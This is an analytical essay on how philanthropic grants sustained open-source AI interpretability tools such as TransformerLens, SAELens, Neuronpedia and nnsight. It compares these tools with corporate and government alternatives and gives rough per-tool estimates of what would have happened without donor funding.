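Agents do not make GPUs cheaper, but a library has to pay for them only occasionally. Testing an adapter on Llama 3.1 405B for an hour would cost about $33, for 11 GPUs at $3 an hour each. A hosted service has to pay for GPUs all year, and renting the equivalent of NDIF's biggest machine for a year would cost more than twice Meyer's yearly stipend. Services like NDIF and Neuronpedia may need more machines if researchers' agents start running experiments around the clock.

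### What happened to other scientific software

Biomedical researchers have had a funder that paid for maintenance. In 2019 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, began a programme called Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS). EOSS funded software that many scientists already used, whereas the Transformative AI Fund looks for projects that are just beginning.

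*Five years of supporting open source software* (Strasser and Hertweck, 2024) describes EOSS grants of $100,000 to $400,000 over two years. By then EOSS had put $53 million into 195 proposals, an average of about $136,000 a year for each, or one and a half times Meyer's stipend. In a survey, 95% of respondents called the funding very or extremely important to their project's success, and 85% said the same about its importance for supporting the main maintainers. The respondents were grantees rating their own funder, and they may have planned to apply again, so the percentages are probably somewhat high.

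The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's evaluation of the programme, *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, found that maintainers of mature projects typically felt able to handle the technical problems but wanted help with project management, building a community of contributors and long-term planning. If interpretability maintainers are similar, coding agents help most with the work they already find manageable.

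The evaluation's summary gives no results for projects after their grants ended. The closest evidence is an example from Strasser and Hertweck, in which PsychoPy, a program for running psychology experiments, used its grant to keep going until its own revenue could support it. TransformerLens and Neuronpedia seem less likely to do the same, since TransformerLens has nothing obvious to sell and Neuronpedia has no plans to make money.

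A more discouraging study, by Cohoon and colleagues, examined 113 projects from a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that aimed to create lasting software communities. During their grants, 89 changed neither who ran them nor how they worked. Only eight became community-run, and another 13 already were at the start. The findings are preliminary, and some projects may have changed after their grants ended. Still, the results suggest that NDIF's own engineers will probably be doing most of the work on nnsight when its NSF award ends in 2028. Having a community would not necessarily solve the funding problem either, because the core developers of the community-run projects still had to raise money.

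Paying maintainers gets more work done. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) compares open-source projects funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, with estimates of what would have happened without the grants. Funded projects made about 2.4 times as many commits (recorded changes to the code), an estimated effect of 0.89 on a logarithmic scale, while the number of contributors hardly changed. The researchers treat the estimates as showing the direction of the effect more than its exact size. They conclude that existing contributors did the extra work, so there may be nobody new to take over when a grant ends.

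It is hard to tell from public records what happened to a tool after its grant ended. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur et al. (2026) looked for the reasons scientific software projects had become inactive, but could not determine a cause from the code repository for 52.5% of the projects they assessed. Some inactive projects are only paused until the next grant or paper. A funder who wants to know whether a tool survived its grant will often have to ask the people who made it.

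EOSS ended after awarding $58 million over six rounds. In May 2026 its former team launched a successor with $20 million from two biomedical funders, Biohub and Wellcome. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) says the new fund will sustain the open software that science depends on. The fund offers up to $1 million for widely used libraries and up to $250,000 for specialised tools with proven users. At Meyer's 2024 rate, $250,000 would pay a maintainer for almost three years. But the first call is only for software that supports the life sciences, so an interpretability library would qualify only if its maintainers could show that biologists rely on it.

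Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software Practical Guide* (2026) argues that research infrastructure needs continuous funding instead of occasional grants, but that some software was never meant to outlive its original project. An SAE set for a model that few people still study may need only permanent hosting and a citation, so that others can find it and repeat published results. TransformerLens, by contrast, needs a maintainer for as long as researchers want to use it on new models.

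## Whether companies or governments would have paid without philanthropy

If companies or governments would have paid for these tools anyway, LTFF's closure matters less, and its earlier grants made less difference than they seem to have. Three tests give indirect evidence:

1. Did another payer produce an open equivalent, and when?
2. Did the organisations that benefited from the tool contribute to it?
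3. Did company or government projects come to depend on it?

A good equivalent that appeared early and lasted would suggest that philanthropy made little difference. The other two tests are harder to interpret. A company may give nothing because it is unwilling to pay, or because it knows someone else is already paying. If a company builds on a free library, it must find the library useful, but it might have written its own if it had to.

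### What other payers built

At least eight other open tools do some of the same work. The records of the tools' latest changes date from different times, so some of the tools may have changed since.

| Tool | Where it was made | Started or released | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Meta | September 2019 | April 2026 |
| baukit | David Bau's lab | 2022 | Unknown |
| pyvene | Stanford University | February 2023 | April 2025 |
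| graphpatch | Evan Lloyd, an individual | 2023 | Unknown |
| Transformer Debugger | OpenAI | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| Penzai | Google DeepMind | 2024 | June 2025 |
| Language-Model-SAEs | Fudan University | 2024 | September 2025 |
| vLLM-Lens | UK AI Security Institute | April 2026 | April 2026 |

Meta's Captum shows that a company can maintain an interpretability library for years. The *captum* page on piwheels, a site that hosts Python packages, lists 12 releases over six and a half years. Meta has a commercial reason to continue, because engineers can use the library on finished products. The paper *Captum* gives the example of explaining to someone why they are seeing a particular film recommendation.

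But Captum mostly estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) point out in *LM Transparency Tool* that such tools can't pick out the part of a model's computation that produced a prediction. Most of them worked at Meta, so they were well placed to know what Captum could do. Captum was already three years old when Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens because the available software frustrated him.

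pyvene comes much closer to replacing TransformerLens. Its user describes an edit in a short configuration that names the layer, the component and the type of change. For example, a researcher can run GPT-2 on "The capital of Italy is" and copy three numbers from one of its activations into a run on "The capital of Spain is". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, used the library to reproduce a well-known experiment on where a larger GPT-2 model stores facts, in about 20 lines of code. Researchers can also publish their edits for others to load, and pyvene works on recurrent networks, an older design that defeats ordinary hooks.

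Wu and colleagues acknowledge that complex edits run slowly in pyvene, and in 2024 they were still looking into training across several GPUs. They name no funder, so Stanford's ordinary research money probably paid for most of the work. Ecosyste.ms' *stanfordnlp/pyvene* records a change to the code on 30 April 2025, when the library was more than two years old. Stanford NLP's *pyvene* still describes it as under active development, although the latest release is only version 0.1.8.

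baukit is weaker evidence of what universities would have done alone. Bau published it in 2022, the year in which Open Philanthropy began to support his research, and it is unclear who paid for the library.

Google DeepMind developed Penzai in response to two limits of TransformerLens, which could not generate text efficiently or spread a model over several chips. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) describes a library that displays a model as a nested list of parts. Researchers insert or replace a part to get an altered copy, without using hooks. Penzai could load Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, but it requires JAX, a Google system for numerical computing, whereas most tools in this field use PyTorch.

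Penzai's paper lists only one author, and The Penzai Authors' *penzai 0.2.5* (2025) states that the software is not an officially supported Google product. According to an automated tracker, beam's *Is google-deepmind/penzai still actively maintained?* (2026), nobody had changed the code in the 11 months to May 2026.

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger had more in common with Neuronpedia. It had pages for a model's neurons, attention heads and SAE latents, with machine-written explanations. It also let people switch off parts of the model without writing code. OpenAI built it to study small language models, and the release covered only GPT-2 models. Users also had to run their own server.

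Ecosyste.ms' *openai/transformer-debugger* dates the project's last change to 4 June 2024, less than three months after its release, and shows no further changes over the next year. The project had more than 4,000 stars on GitHub, so it didn't stop for lack of interest. Staff turnover may have contributed. William S writes in *William S's Shortform* that he managed the four-person team behind the tool and resigned in February 2024, the month before its release.

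*Language-Model-SAEs*, from Fudan's OpenMOSS team, is the nearest equivalent to SAELens. In October 2024 the team used it to release Llama Scope, 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The library can now train several newer designs, including cross-layer transcoders, and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. But its developers had help from the tools they might otherwise have replaced. They credit an early version of SAELens as a major inspiration and say they rely heavily on TransformerLens, which they supply in a modified copy. They also warn that their examples are out of date and that some features don't work because they lack the time to fix them.

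A researcher who only needed to read and change activations would have had several options by the end of 2023. SAELens had fewer alternatives, and none of them offered a public site with nearly as many models as Neuronpedia.

### Who contributed, and who came to depend on the tools

No company is known to have paid for TransformerLens. Nanda worked at Google DeepMind when he approved his $13,000 regrant, but the money came from Manifund's donors. Neuronpedia, however, received a grant from OpenAI in 2024 and later support from Anthropic. CoreWeave provided computing to EleutherAI, which also had several corporate donors.

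Companies will pay for shared software that their whole business needs. Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, for example, sponsor PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, from which programmers download most open interpretability libraries. But an interpretability library may matter to only one small team in such a company, so the company has much less reason to support it.

Meta, for example, used TransformerLens in its LM Transparency Tool, which traces a prediction back to the attention heads and neurons that contributed most to it. Tufanov and colleagues relied on TransformerLens to capture the activations because it already had hooks for many models. Users could add any of those models by putting its name in a settings file, but they had to write connecting code for others.

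That saved Meta some work, but the team put its own interface between the two programs, so it could have switched to another library without starting again. Anthropic's circuit-tracer similarly depended on TransformerLens at first and later gained a version that used nnsight. Google would have found it harder to replace Neuronpedia for Gemma Scope, because it would have needed a website, explanations for millions of latents, and people to run the site.

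Publicly funded projects have also used these tools. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced a collaboration with NDIF. The European cluster described in *eDIF* (2025) uses nnsight and follows NDIF's design, so that researchers can run the same experiments on either service. But nnsight had both philanthropic and government funding, so its influence in Europe can't be credited to philanthropy alone.

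### What governments chose to fund

The US government has put far more into open models than into tools for studying them. In 2025 NSF committed $75 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. Nvidia added $77 million, which CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes as technology, resources and expertise instead of cash. Ai2 will build models for American scientists, and four universities will receive support. Ai2's *OMAI compute now live* reports that the project's first Nvidia machines were coming into use by 2026.

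This should help interpretability researchers, because Ai2 publishes its training data and methods as well as its models' parameters. A researcher who finds a strange latent can look for the text that produced it. But the programme doesn't pay for the software needed to find the latent. NSF's share alone is more than eight times its award for NDIF and more than 800 times Bryce Meyer's stipend for 2024.

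The money came from NSF's programme for mid-scale research infrastructure, which funds projects larger than individual research grants but smaller than large national facilities. A single maintainer's salary is far too small for that programme. NSF also normally makes awards to institutions, so a freelance maintainer would need a university or nonprofit to apply and would probably have to present the work as research or training.

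Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has paid its own staff to write an open interpretability tool. The tool, vLLM-Lens, adds hooks to vLLM, the fast program that Neuronpedia's engine also uses. Sid Black of AISI reports that it ran 8 to 44 times as fast as existing alternatives on a single GPU. But the team tested it on the British supercomputer for which it had tuned the software, and expected a new version of nnsight to close most of the gap (*vLLM-Lens*).

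The developers gave up some flexibility for this speed, and *vLLM-lens* directs people who need more to nnsight or TransformerLens. The tool also works with Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models. This helps explain why a government paid for it, since its own researchers needed it every week. It appeared nearly three years after the first grants to Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom, too late to have replaced either.

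AISI says it also has more than £15 million for outside research. Its research agenda, *Interpretability*, calls for better lie detectors, cheaper ways to train SAEs and more reliable steering methods, but not for maintaining a software library. A SAELens maintainer could perhaps win a grant to make training cheaper, but would then have to fit bug fixes around the research.

The institute also hires people to do this work. AISI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* lists projects that use SAEs and other methods of looking inside models. Bloom, who originally wrote SAELens, now leads the team. So the British government pays Bloom for the institute's own research, while David Chanin maintains the library from outside the institute.

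Governments can pay existing maintainers of open software, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency does, but none of that agency's money is known to have gone to an interpretability library. A government would probably have paid the maintainer of an interpretability library only after an institution had hired them, as Northeastern hired NDIF's engineers.

### Why the early grants look hard to replace

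The case that philanthropy filled a gap is strongest for the twelve months from mid-2023. Bloom and Johnny Lin needed money to live on while their tools had few users. NSF had not yet announced NDIF. Anthropic had Garcon, but outsiders couldn't use it. OpenAI released its debugger only late in that period and soon stopped changing it. Once the independent tools were good enough, Google and Anthropic put their own public demonstrations on Neuronpedia, though both could have afforded to build their own sites.

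Regrants and LTFF stipends also went to people whom a company or government programme would have struggled to pay. A government panel would have wanted an institution and a detailed plan, but Bloom and Lin both worked independently and soon abandoned their original plans.

One reply is that companies may have held back because the work was already under way. Google needed some way for people to look up what Gemma Scope's latents responded to. If Neuronpedia had not existed, Google could have paid for a website itself, given that it could store 110 petabytes of activations for the next release. The site would probably have covered only Gemma, though, and other companies might have built their own in different formats or published only the parameters. Researchers would still have had something to work with, but less of it, and they would have had more trouble comparing models.

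Neuronpedia also received company money, through a 2024 grant from OpenAI, so philanthropy wasn't the only possible way for Lin to keep it going. But OpenAI isn't known to have given more since, while donors later recommended $133,000 for Decode and supported it in other ways.

### Why the grants may have changed less than they seem to

The best counterargument is that volunteers and universities would have written substitutes, as they had already begun to do. *graphpatch* explains that researchers shouldn't have to rewrite a model's code just to see its activations, which is much the same complaint that led to TransformerLens. pyvene came from a university and lasted, and TransformerLens began as one researcher's side project.

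This argument is largely convincing for code libraries. Without the grants, researchers would still have had a working library, though perhaps one that was slower or covered fewer models. But they might have lost the advantages of sharing one. Johnson observes that every library of this kind has its own conventions for locating an activation, so a student who learns one in a course has to learn new conventions to use another. A single well-maintained library makes it easier to teach students and to reuse other people's experiments.

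The argument is weaker for a website. Several people can each write a small library in their spare time, but they can't easily split the work of running a server that holds tens of millions of latents, and someone has to pay for the GPUs every month. Lin had been unable to raise that money from the public.

A related argument is that philanthropy only made the tools arrive sooner, which is probably true of SAELens, but a few months can be worth a lot. If the library arrived six months early and saved 200 researchers two days a month each, it would have saved 2,400 days of work in that time, worth $720,000 at $300 a day. Known early grants to Bloom came to about $103,000. If only 20 researchers had used the library in those months, the saving would have been $72,000, less than the grants.

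The actual number of early users isn't public. The value of the time they saved also depends on how they used it. Some of it went into work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that proved disappointing, and Google DeepMind later concluded that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. But a good library could also help researchers learn sooner that the results were disappointing and move on.

The last argument is that donors paid for work that rich companies could easily have funded. Companies certainly had the money. Goodfire raised $50 million in a single round in 2025, and all the known maintainer grants for TransformerLens total about a third of one per cent of that. Meyer also promised in the Manifund appeal that the new version would work in closed environments, with models that aren't on Hugging Face, so a company could use it on its own private models.

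Companies that could afford to pay for these tools would not necessarily have had a reason to. Suppose five companies each save two weeks of an engineer's time a year, worth about $12,000. Their combined savings of $60,000 are less than the $90,000 that LTFF reportedly gave Meyer for a year, so even a perfectly organised group of companies would not have covered it. Most of the benefit went to others, and when Nanda explained his own contribution, he stressed the value of such tools to people outside big organisations.

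Companies that needed tools for larger models tended to build their own. Goodfire did this for its trillion-parameter work and didn't release the code. If donors had refused to pay for TransformerLens, companies might have done the same, leaving independent researchers no better off. The argument that companies should pay is stronger for Neuronpedia now, since Anthropic and Google both use it to present their work. A donor could reasonably ask them to cover most of the hosting costs for their own releases.

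### Whether donors tied the tools too closely to SAEs

Philanthropy could also have done harm by paying for the wrong thing. Donors supported SAELens, Neuronpedia and EleutherAI's team when enthusiasm for SAEs was highest, and much of the resulting code and data is about SAE latents. If researchers give up on SAEs, SAELens and many of Neuronpedia's stored pages will lose most of their purpose.

Donors rarely asked for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The first grants to Bloom and Lin were for other projects, and Open Philanthropy supported Nora Belrose's research in general. The researchers chose SAEs themselves. OpenAI, Google and Fudan made the same choice, so the enthusiasm came from the field as a whole. AISI's research agenda still includes cheaper SAE training, but it also contains a warning about the method's known faults.

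The tools have also changed. Neuronpedia now features newer methods most prominently on its front page. In November 2026 it added ICA Lens, presumably named after independent component analysis, a much older technique for separating mixed signals. EleutherAI's team had moved on to training data. TransformerLens and nnsight never depended on SAEs, because hooks work the same way whatever a researcher does with the activations.

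SAELens is the hardest tool to defend against this objection, but if few people still need it, its maintainers can stop developing it and users can keep the code. The more lasting loss would be researchers' time. Free tools made SAEs the easiest method to try, so some researchers may have chosen them when a simple probe would have worked better.

### A verdict for each tool

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely each outcome would have been if philanthropic donors had paid for none of the tools.

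| Tool | Most likely outcome without philanthropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | A similar first version, then little upkeep, with users moving to other libraries | 75% |
| SAELens | A comparable library some months later | 70% |
| Neuronpedia | A small site or none, and perhaps separate company sites | 65% |
| sparsify and Delphi | Other ways to train SAEs, but a longer wait for cheap labels | 60% |
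| nnsight and NDIF | A similar public service, possibly a year or so later | 60% |
| Guide Labs' models | Investors pay, perhaps after a slower start | 55% |
| Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope | The same trained files, with less help for people using them | 90% |
| circuit-tracer | A public version from Anthropic, after more work on the parts it borrowed | 80% |

Neuronpedia is the case where philanthropy most likely gave researchers something they would otherwise have lacked, but this is uncertain because the size of OpenAI's grant is unknown. If the grant was enough for a year or more, Lin might have kept going without donors until Anthropic wanted to support him. If it was small, donors probably kept the site running.

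For TransformerLens, the gap was in maintenance, and it narrowed quickly. NSF announced its support for nnsight's engineers in May 2024, a month after Meyer took over, so a well-maintained alternative would soon have been available. His stipend mainly helped people who already had experiments and teaching material written for TransformerLens. Because there were many of these users and the grants were small, the grants could have been good value even if the field would have kept going without them.

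The conclusion about nnsight is less certain, mainly because it is hard to tell how much Open Philanthropy's earlier support helped Bau win the NSF award.
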